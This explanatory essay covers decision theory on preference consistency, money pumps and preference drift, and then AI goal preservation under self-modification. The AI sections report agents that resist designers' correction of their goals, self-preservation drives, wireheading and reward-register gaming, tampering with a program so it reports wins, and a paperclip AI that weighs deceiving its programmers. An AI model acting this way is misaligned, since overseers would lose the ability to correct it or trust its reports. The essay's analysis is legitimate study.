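# Whether preferences stay stable when an agent can change them, and how the order of options shifts them

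## What it means for preferences to be consistent, to change and to drift

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, and its central notion is preference. An agent, meaning anyone or anything that deliberates and acts, prefers one option to another if it would rather have the first. The standard theory takes an agent's preferences as given and describes which choices fit them. But preferences change. People acquire tastes by habit and revise them on reflection, and a program with access to its own code could in principle rewrite the part that determines what it pursues.

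Preferences are cyclic when they form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can have one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She therefore prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes the sweeter coffee more, so she prefers C to A.

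If she could change her own preferences, would she end up with a ranking that has no cycles? Do her preferences shift with the order in which a waiter offers the cups, or with how he describes them, and does the shift last? If she wrote down one ranking and kept to it, would her preferences stop shifting?

### The four axioms and the theorem

A preference ordering is a ranking of options by what the agent would rather have. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which numbers can stand in for such an ordering. Their options are lotteries, each of which yields one of several outcomes with known probabilities; a sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome. Write L ≽ M when the agent either prefers L to M or rates them equal. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*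 (2022), the axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Someone who can neither rank the loss of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda nor call the two equally bad violates it.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries must prefer cherries to strawberries.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. With $100, $10 and slow death by torture, some risk of torture must be small enough that the gamble for $100 is worth exactly a sure $10.
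- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as one that yields M with probability p and N otherwise, for any N and any p above zero. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails".

The pyramid and panda examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff. The fruit and torture examples come from the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, who asks in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* whether a person who refuses the torture gamble at any odds is really irrational. He also doubts completeness, since he finds nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options. One form of this inability is a preferential gap, where a person prefers neither of two options, yet the two are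 not tied, because slightly improving one does not make the person prefer it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, from which anyone can recover her whole ranking. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

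and L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). An agent who ranks gambles in this way is an expected utility maximiser. Her utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit: multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant changes nothing, much as multiplying a Celsius temperature by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit.

*Decision Theory*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can choose Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between the two when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. On a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

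No such numbers exist for the coffee drinker, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

The theorem applies to one preference ordering at one moment. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function describes them. This does not show how she came to satisfy the axioms, whether through upbringing, reflection or repeated losses of money, or that she does any calculating. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximised expected utility, and the theory assesses what a decision procedure produces. Philosophers dispute whether utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, or is only a convenient notation for preferences, and the mathematics does not settle the question.

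The four axioms also do not require preferences to be stable. An agent could satisfy them all on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another. Hausman notes that economists further assume, often without saying so, that preferences are stable and do not depend on framing. He thinks rationality may require some stability, but sees nothing irrational in changing one's preferences; the stability assumption mainly keeps the theory usable. Anyone who wants an agent's utility function to stay fixed has to argue for that separately, as the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong does.

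### A basic money pump

According to the usual argument, the coffee drinker should care that no utility function fits her preferences because someone could exploit her with a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off by her own ranking.

Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic chooses the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by only $500, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But a $1,000 difference matters more to her than prestige, so she prefers C to A. The dean charges $20 a swap, and she pays to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

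He need not charge for every swap. In the pizza-topping version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), two of the three swaps are free, and the buyer pays one penny in total to end up with the original topping.

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff name two conditions for the money-pump argument. It must be possible to combine the options with money, and the agent must always be willing to pay some sum for the next swap, however much she has already paid. The basic form of the argument also assumes that she considers each offer without looking ahead, though Gustafsson builds other money pumps for agents who do look ahead.

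Even where the conditions hold, the pump is a reason to get rid of the cycle but not a reason to adopt any particular ranking in its place. Three options have six strict orderings, and Yudkowsky points out that any consistent one would have saved the penny. The academic can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different contract at the top. Reversing her preference for C over A gives the ranking A, B, C, reversing A over B gives B, C, A, and reversing B over C gives C, A, B.

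Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout the trades. Without that assumption, the dean can't tell from the trades alone whether the academic's preferences are cyclic or have changed. Suppose she starts with the consistent ranking C, B, A, which turns into A, B, C once she has the assistant professorship. She pays for C, then for B, then for A. She makes the same trades and loses the same $60 as someone with cyclic preferences, but her preferences are never cyclic. To tell the two cases apart, the dean would have to ask her about all three pairs at one sitting, before any contract changed hands.

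### Preferences, choices and answers

The ledger records choices, which are not the same as preferences. As Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff put it, preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to states of mind, an approach that became known as revealed preference theory. Under this definition nobody would have a gap in her preferences, since she always ends up doing something.

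Hausman uses the example of Romeo to object to defining preference by choice. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, he would prefer death to eloping with Juliet. He actually prefers eloping but falsely believes it is impossible. Choices are therefore evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about what the agent believes. The objection is weaker for agents without states of mind, which Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff say include machines, plants and institutions. An observer can still reconstruct a ranking from these agents' behaviour, as long as the observer does not claim that it describes a mental state.

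Stated preferences are the answers people give when asked what they prefer. They cover more than choices do, because a person can say which lottery prize she would rather win even though she cannot choose it. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe two ways to interpret such answers. One treats an answer as behaviour like any other, which a wish for privacy or status can influence. The other treats it as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, which makes it hard to explain how the answer could be false. A shopper who says she prefers wholemeal bread but buys white may be trying to impress the interviewer, may think the shop has run out of wholemeal, or may have changed her mind on the way there.

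### Four reasons why an answer changes

When an agent gives one answer in March and a different one in April, her preferences may not have changed, and if they did, she may not have intended the change.

A person's choice can change when only the presentation of the options has changed. An order effect is a difference in choice or judgement that comes only from the sequence in which options or questions appear. For example, a diner who hears the specials might order the soup, but would have ordered the fish if the waiter had read the list in reverse. A framing effect comes only from how the same options are described, as when a shopper takes mince marked "90 per cent lean" but leaves the same mince marked "10 per cent fat". Researchers can detect either effect by restoring the original order or label. If the old answer returns, they need not suppose that the underlying preference changed.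 If the new answer persists, the presentation may have started a change that has outlasted it.

In other cases the agent has learned something. A person buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, then comes to disbelieve it and stops preferring that toothpaste. She wants healthy teeth as much as before; only the means has changed. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff set out a model of such cases that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977. The agent attaches a fixed utility to every complete way the world might be, and her utility U(X) for a proposition X is the probability-weighted average over the worlds in which X is true. When she becomes certain of some proposition E, her new utility for X is her old utility for X and E together:

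U_E(X) = U(X and E).

An observer can check whether learning explains a change in preference. Before the agent sees any evidence, the observer asks which toothpaste she would prefer if fluoride turned out to be useless. If her later preference matches that answer, learning is enough to explain the change. Persuading her that the new evidence was mistaken should also bring back her old preference.

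Preference drift is a lasting change that the agent did not choose and that no new information about the options explains. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff mention a person who grows tired of her favourite mustard, brand A, and starts to like brand C better. If she has learned nothing new about either brand and never set out to change, her new preference should persist even when someone offers her the jars in the reverse order. It should also last for weeks, unlike an appetite that goes away after a meal. And no one should have been able to predict it from her earlier answers about what she would prefer if she learned particular facts. If she used to rank brand B between the two, it may now belong above or below A, so even a single drifted preference can leave the rest of a ranking unsettled.

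In practice, drift is hard to distinguish from learning, because an observer can nearly always suppose that some unnoticed information caused the change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion are compatible with stable preferences. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that belief change can explain every case, because models of it work under fairly strong constraints.

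Self-modification occurs when an agent deliberately changes its own preferences or decision rule. A smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking has a meta-preference, which is a preference about what her preferences should be. She may act on it by enrolling in a course meant to end her craving. Unlike someone whose taste for cigarettes simply fades, she can name the change beforehand and takes a step to bring it about.

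People may not be able to change their preferences at will. In a 1998 example retold by Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, the philosopher Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself prefer the useless extras his firm sells, because this helps him sell them. After the firm lays him off, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers how he came to like them and does not act on that liking. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine, and that preferring at will can succeed only if the agent forgets having done it or takes on the commitments that come with a real preference. One could also say that the salesman had the preference and overruled it. Either way, the offer tests the preference because his reason for adopting it has gone. A salesman who had drifted into liking the extras would have no such memory and would probably take the car.

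## Why an agent with consistent goals would keep them

A program that can rewrite its own code could change what it wants far more thoroughly than the car salesman did. According to the best-known argument on the question, though, its goals would mostly stay the same, because an agent that consults its goals before changing them will usually find that they give it reason not to.

### Omohundro's argument

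In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its goals. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He calls the protection of goals a "drive", which the abstract of his *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Nobody would therefore have to program a system to protect its goals.

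His argument rests on four premises:

- The agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals.
- Changing its own software is one of those actions, and the agent can foresee roughly what the changed version would do.
- The agent judges that future by the goals it has now.
- A version with different goals would do less for the present ones.

If all four hold, the agent expects a change of goals to turn out badly and refuses it.

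Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. A random fault, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, might give it the goal of burning them. Suppose it expects to save 1,000 books if it stays as it is and to burn 1,000 if it changes. The altered agent would count the burning as a success, but the decision belongs to the current agent, which still loves books and would judge the change as leaving it 2,000 books worse off.

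The same premises favour many other changes. A chess-playing robot has a strong reason to install a faster way of searching through moves, because it will then win more games. But Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot will resist if someone tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro also thinks that an agent would first remove its inconsistencies and store its goals explicitly. Whether or not this is right, an agent whose goals are already consistent has this reason to keep them.

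The third of the four premises needs the most care because the exact goal matters. The chess robot will have a register in its memory that records how many games it has won. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register, the robot can raise the number and stop playing. Omohundro compares this to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. If the utility function rewards actual wins, raising the number doesn't increase the robot's utility.

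### Three ways to value the future

The third premise can also fail if designers write the agent's calculation incorrectly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) writes the calculation in three ways and proves that only one protects the original goal.

At each step in this model, the agent acts in the world and picks the utility function it will use at the next step, which can be the one it already has. The environment then returns an observation. The utility function scores the history so far from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores of all future steps, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

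Write uₜ for the agent's utility function at step t and hₜ for the history up to the end of that step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action given the history. E_same stands for the expected value on the assumption that the present policy will choose every later action. E_actual allows for changes, so that each later action comes from whichever policy the agent has installed by then. The three agents maximise the following sums:

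- Hedonistic: E_same[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Ignorant: E_same[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Realistic: E_actual[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function, but predicts the future as though modifying itself would not change its behavior. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would behave.

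Everitt and his co-authors illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The interface has a bug. If the agent submits a certain command, its utility function becomes "return 1", which gives every history the top score. Suppose that it can submit the command alongside an ordinary move, that γ is 0.9, and that it expects an average reward of 0.6 a step while it cares about chess and 0.1 a step once it does not. These numbers are only for illustration, but they show how each agent would compare its options:

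| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of submitting the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command because its new utility function will always give it the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy can achieve a higher hedonistic sum than one that always switches to this utility function. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and it could be hard to stop.

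The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options. It might leave itself alone, or it might submit the command by accident or damage its own circuits, because it does not realise that either would affect its play.

The realistic agent refuses to change its goals because it expects 0.6 from the current move and then only 0.1 per step from a successor with no interest in winning, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.5.

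The theorem about realistic agents extends beyond the chess case. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step its current policy picks an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have picked. The proof goes step by step. If the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some observation, its expected total utility would fall, because the model gives every possible observation some probability. An optimal agent therefore never installs such a policy. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, but that weaker result also holds for ignorant agents, which may just as well pick a policy that ruins them.

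Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents score well on their original utility function, since these agents are defined as maximizing its expected total. Their paper is more useful for showing what goes wrong when part of this definition is missing. An agent that does not foresee the effects of a change, or that judges the future by its later goals, has no reason to keep its current goals.

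The theorem also requires the agent to know which modification each of its actions makes. Neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe may depend on the modifications, so a change can't add or subtract utility in itself, and the environment can't respond to it. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function. A realistic agent might leave its goal alone but tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

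Designers also do not always want an agent to keep its original goal. If they specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn better values by gradually updating its utility function, it will want to change itself so that it no longer learns.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No actual agent finds the best action every time. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to ask whether a nearly perfect agent will keep its goals nearly unchanged. They considered four imperfections: the agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too steeply.

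For each, they calculated how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the most it could still get. In the table below, ε is the size of the error. The right-hand column uses γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the most an agent can lose is 10, except in the last row. In that row, the agent discounts at γ when the correct factor is δ, and k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discounting to halve the weight of a reward.

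| Imperfection | Bound on the loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions up to ε worse than the best | the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.7 |
| Discounting too steep | roughly (2δᵏ − 1)/(1 − δ) | about 8.5 out of 20, if δ is 0.95 |

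Only the bound for imperfect choice depends on t, and because the agent discounts future losses, this bound grows exponentially until the agent may have lost everything. Looking ahead from step 1, the agent counts a loss of 10 at step 67 as 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. An agent whose choices can fall short by 0.01 may therefore install a policy that will be useless from step 67 onwards. The more steeply it discounts, the sooner this can happen.

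The other imperfections can be harmful, as the 8.5 shows, but the harm does not build up. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still chooses perfectly by that function, so it has the same reason as Omohundro's book lover to reject any successor that would pursue something else. Its goal therefore stays exactly as wrong as it was at the start. When ε is zero, the bound for imperfect choice is also zero, which matches the theorem about perfect agents.

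These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every slightly careless agent would deteriorate like this. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any step and that no human operator corrects it. They suspect that more realistic models of error would show similar growth, but they have not proved it. The loss is never more than ε when measured from the start with the agent's own discounting, so it matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does, such as a designer who made the agent discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

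Telling the agent that it makes mistakes would not obviously help either, because it would have to reason about the warning with the same imperfect judgement. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### When other people respond to the goal

A perfect agent may also have good reason to change its goals. In his talk, Omohundro gives three exceptions to his argument. One is an agent whose utility function refers to itself. For instance, the agent might value the time during which its stored utility function is zero, and the best way to increase that time is to overwrite the function. Another is an agent whose utility function takes up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting the parts it expects never to use. Omohundro thinks neither of these two is likely to matter much.

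The third exception, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, arises when others can see what the agent values. An agent might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would harm the agent too. If it then shows the new function to its rivals, they have a reason to leave it alone.

In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argued that a person can have reason to adopt a preference simply because having it would serve the preferences she already has. One of his cases is deterrence. A government wants to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate, but once an attack has happened, retaliation would only kill more people. If the enemy knows that the government thinks this way, it won't believe the threat. If the government really came to prefer retaliation,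 the enemy would believe the threat and probably not attack.

In 2020 the economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström applied similar reasoning to AI in *An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis*. On his blog, Häggström (2020) describes the paper as a closer look at Omohundro's theory for an AI that has to deal with other agents. In one of the paper's cases, an AI foresees that someone will blackmail it and that, given its present goals, it would give in. It therefore gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in, and makes the change in a way that convinces potential blackmailers.

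Suppose an AI has resources worth 100, and a blackmailer demands 40 and threatens to destroy 70 if it refuses. Paying leaves the AI with 60 and refusing leaves it with 30, so it pays, and a blackmailer who knows this makes the threat. Now suppose the AI modifies itself so that it never pays. It keeps all 100 if the blackmailer sees this and gives up, but only 30 if he carries out the threat anyway. If p is the chance that he carries it out, the AI can expect 100 − 70p with the change and 60 without it. The change is worthwhile by the AI's original goals as long as p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

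Another case in the paper is an AI that wants to make paperclips and is being questioned by its programmers. Its best option would be to keep that goal, trick them into thinking it is friendly, and turn everyone into paperclips once it was powerful enough. But if they are likely to detect the deception, it may do better to actually become friendly. It would then no longer want to make the paperclips when it had the power to, and it would have no reason to change back, because Omohundro's argument would now apply to its new goal.

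These agents satisfy the first three of Omohundro's premises. They foresee the change and judge it by their present goals. The fourth fails because a successor with different goals would serve their present goals better. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover them either, because it assumes that an agent's modifications don't affect what it observes. That assumption is false when a blackmailer reads the AI's modified utility function and leaves.

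An agent with consistent goals might still agree to change them if someone offered it something in return. Omohundro lists a system so poor that it accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, a defeated military system that prefers altered goals to destruction, and a criminal system that agrees to value obeying the law in order to stay out of prison. He calls such situations rare and artificial, but that seems too hasty, at least for systems that others can inspect, pay or shut down.

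One could reply that the AI facing blackmail doesn't need to change its goals. It could just adopt a plan of never paying and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. That works if the blackmailer believes the AI will keep to the plan even when paying would be better for it. If he can read its code, he may find a rewritten utility function more convincing than a promise.

### Change by small steps

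In all these cases, the agent faces one large change and can foresee the result. A series of small changes is harder to judge, because a different version of the agent makes each decision.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the essayist Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for $1 million, because as a pacifist he doesn't want the deaths that would follow. Omohundro makes the same argument about machines. Alexander then offers Gandhi $1 million to take a weaker pill, which would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives, so he takes the pill.

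Alexander keeps repeating the offer. The original Gandhi might be happy to take five pills for $5 million and stop at 95 per cent pacifism. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90. If every version of Gandhi accepts becoming up to five points less pacifist, each one lowers the limit, until Gandhi is killing everyone he meets.

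This happens because each version looks only at the next few pills. Suppose instead that every version foresees what all the later ones will do, and will accept the money only if the final level is no more than five points below his own. Alexander does not do this calculation, but his numbers make it possible. One has to start from the end, with 100 pills on offer and the last one taking Gandhi to zero:

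- At levels 1 to 5, he takes the pill. He will slide to zero, but that is at most five points away.
- At level 6, he refuses. One more pill would take him to 5, and from there he would slide to zero, six points below where he is.
- At levels 7 to 11, he takes the pill, because he knows he will stop at 6.
- At level 12, he refuses, because one more pill would lead to 6.

The pattern continues upwards, with Gandhi refusing the pill at every multiple of six. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops at 96 per cent, the highest multiple of six under 100. He needs no promise or outside help to stop, because at 96 he can see that a fifth pill would lead him to 90.

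Where he stops depends on details unrelated to pacifism. If the supply ran out at 4 per cent instead of zero, he would refuse at 10, 16, 22 and so on up to 100, so he would turn down the first pill. Where he stops also depends on his later selves being far-sighted. If the version at 96 per cent were short-sighted and took one more pill, the far-sighted versions after him would carry on to 90. If the supply never ran out, there would be no last pill to reason back from. A Gandhi who expected every later version to keep accepting would then have to refuse at the start, giving up what Alexander calls basically a free million dollars.

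Alexander's solution is a fixed limit that the original Gandhi sets before taking any pills. He calls it a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on one option among many because it stands out. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. He then collects $5 million and stays at 95 per cent. The oath alone may be weak, since Gandhi at 95 per cent would like to replace it with one that sets the limit at 90 per cent. The arrangement with the friend is stronger because it gives him a reason to stop that doesn't depend on how much he still cares about pacifism.

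Alexander has the same trouble with a computer game. He wants to stop playing *Civilization* at midnight because he has work the next day. But at midnight, ten more minutes of play seem very attractive and ten minutes of sleep hardly matter, so he plays until 12:10, when he faces the same choice again. He can still be playing at sunrise. The passing of time changes what he wants much as a pill would. If he settles on midnight early in the evening, he can later weigh stopping at midnight against giving up the only limit he is likely to respect and probably playing all night. Otherwise he would weigh it against stopping at 12:10, which would always seem better.

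An agent that used the realistic sum would compare whole courses of action from the start. It would use the first Gandhi's utility function to score the last Gandhi, on the streets of Delhi, and no amount of money would make that outcome acceptable. It could still take some pills if it expected to stop in time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it excludes rewards for self-modification and Gandhi is paid to modify himself.

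Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post *Mahatma Armstrong* describes an agent whose values change step by step without anyone offering him money. Armstrong imagines that he wants to be more altruistic and changes himself to care more about other people. The new Armstrong wants to extend his concern to animals. Later versions extend it to all living things, because they find it hard to say which creatures are sentient, and then to everything that exists, because the line between living and non-living things also seems arbitrary. The last version notices that animals kill one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

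Gandhi's original preferences give him a reason to refuse every pill, and only the money outweighs it. Armstrong has a meta-preference for becoming more altruistic, which favours the first step, so judging a change by his present goals doesn't give him a reason to leave them alone. He would have to foresee the whole series to know that it ends with something he would hate, and people trying to improve their values often can't predict where the improvements will lead. Armstrong didn't claim that such a slide was inevitable, but he thought it plausible enough to want his initial values to prevail wherever they conflicted sharply with the ones he might end up with.

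## Whether an inconsistent agent would make itself consistent

Omohundro's book lover can judge a proposed change by its current goals, but the academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A has no single ranking to judge by. Omohundro simply expected agents like her to remove their inconsistencies first.

Stuart Armstrong put this expectation more carefully in *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015). He calls it almost a theorem that an expected utility maximiser will remain one when it can modify itself or build successors. There are many exceptions. For example, other agents may care how the agent works inside or put social pressure on it to change, the agent's limited abilities may affect what it wants, or it may not trust its own later decisions. Armstrong considers the converse somewhat stronger, that any other kind of agent comes under pressure to become an expected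 utility maximiser, or at least to behave exactly like one. Such an agent could therefore keep its odd preferences if its choices matched those of some maximiser.

The pressure on an agent to become consistent comes from money pumps, which are situations in which it loses money or power for nothing. Armstrong argues that violating transitivity or independence exposes an agent to them. The more likely the agent is to face them, the greater the pressure. He assumes completeness and continuity, although an agent with preferential gaps violates completeness. He meant the post to start a line of research, and it contains no proof.

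His prediction will come true only if the inconsistency leaves the agent worse off even when it thinks ahead, and the agent actually faces situations where this happens. The agent must also see the result as a loss. And it must be able to change its preferences and have no easier way to avoid the loss.

### A money pump for agents who think ahead

Suppose the dean offers the academic C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus $20. If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last. Once she held B, she would pay the $20 to get A back. Accepting B would therefore leave her with A less $20, and she prefers C to that. So she accepts C, refuses B and keeps the assistant professorship without paying anything.

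Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way to exploit her anyway. She again starts with A, and the dean announces the following offers:

1. He will leave her alone for $20. If she pays, she keeps A and the dealings end.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A. If she accepts, the dealings end.
3. If she refuses again, he will offer her C for A, and the dealings end whatever she answers.

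At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

In an earlier money pump for agents with foresight, the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses. This relies on her trusting herself to choose rationally even after she has made an irrational choice, when she would have reason to doubt herself. In the newer version, the rational choice at each offer ends the dealings, so she needs to trust herself only while she has made no mistakes. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the sequence so that she pays over $1,000,000, as long as adding a penny to every option would not change her preferences.

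### How often the agent would pay

Few academics will ever meet such a dean, but this does not matter to Gustafsson, who wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. He thinks that whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations she happens to face, so one possible money pump is enough. He says he isn't trying to show that preferences without cycles are useful. But Armstrong is predicting what agents will do, so it matters a great deal to his argument how likely they are to meet a money pump.

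Suppose changing her preferences would cost the academic $500 in time and trouble, and one decision in 1,000 loses her $20. She loses an average of two cents per decision, so the change pays for itself only after 25,000 decisions. Armstrong says an agent is under no pressure to become consistent if it makes one decision, but under a lot if it makes trillions of related ones. The decisions have to be related because the dean can only take her round the cycle if she still holds one contract when he offers the next. If she chose between A and B this year, and between B and C at another university ten years later, nobody would profit from her inconsistency.

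Making many decisions can also change how an agent should treat risk, even if nobody tries to exploit it. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong replaced the independence axiom with the condition that a gamble whose results hardly vary is worth about as much as a guaranteed payment. He concluded that an agent facing many reasonable gambles should treat them together roughly as an expected utility maximiser would.

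For example, suppose an agent values a gamble at its average result minus half its standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread. This rule violates independence. If someone offers the agent an even chance of gaining $2.50 or losing $1, the average is $0.75 and the standard deviation is $1.75, so the agent values the bet at −$0.125 and refuses it. Fifty independent bets like this have an average total of $37.50 but a standard deviation of only about $12.37, because gains and losses partly cancel out. The agent would value all fifty together at about $31.31, but if it considered them one at a time, it would refuse every one. As the number of bets grows, the agent's value for the whole series approaches $0.75 per bet, the value that an agent maximising expected money would assign.

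### Sticking to a plan

The academic might be able to avoid paying without changing her preferences. She could plan to refuse everything the dean offers and then stick to the plan, which is resolute choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that someone with cyclic preferences about pizza toppings could refuse to trade if she knows that the seller is trying to pump her.

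Gustafsson's argument excludes this by assuming that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen, an assumption he calls decision-tree separability. "Memoryless" is a slightly misleading word for it, since the academic can remember all the dean's earlier offers but can't treat a lapsed offer as a reason for what she does now.

Resolute choice becomes harder to defend at the third offer. The academic has refused twice and still has A. The dean now offers her C for free, she prefers C, and there will be no more offers. Under her plan, she must refuse. She adopted the plan to avoid paying $20, but she no longer risks paying it. Gustafsson thinks choosing A here is irrational, because her preference for C already takes into account everything she cares about.

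He also considers ways for her to follow the plan without acting against her preferences. She could stop preferring C when she adopts the plan, but then she would be giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what she should do according to the money-pump argument. She could make herself unable to accept, like Odysseus at the mast. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option to the original problem, one that could be so expensive that she wouldn't choose it. Or she could care about sticking to plans for its own sake, and so prefer keeping the plan and getting A to breaking it and getting C. He thinks it would be irrational to care about a plan that no longer does anything for her.

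One person who replied to the LessWrong question rejected separability altogether, arguing that an agent must reject it to succeed in some decision problems. Someone online proposed a similar policy to Gustafsson, who answered that it was a form of resolute choice and that he didn't see why artificial agents should be different.

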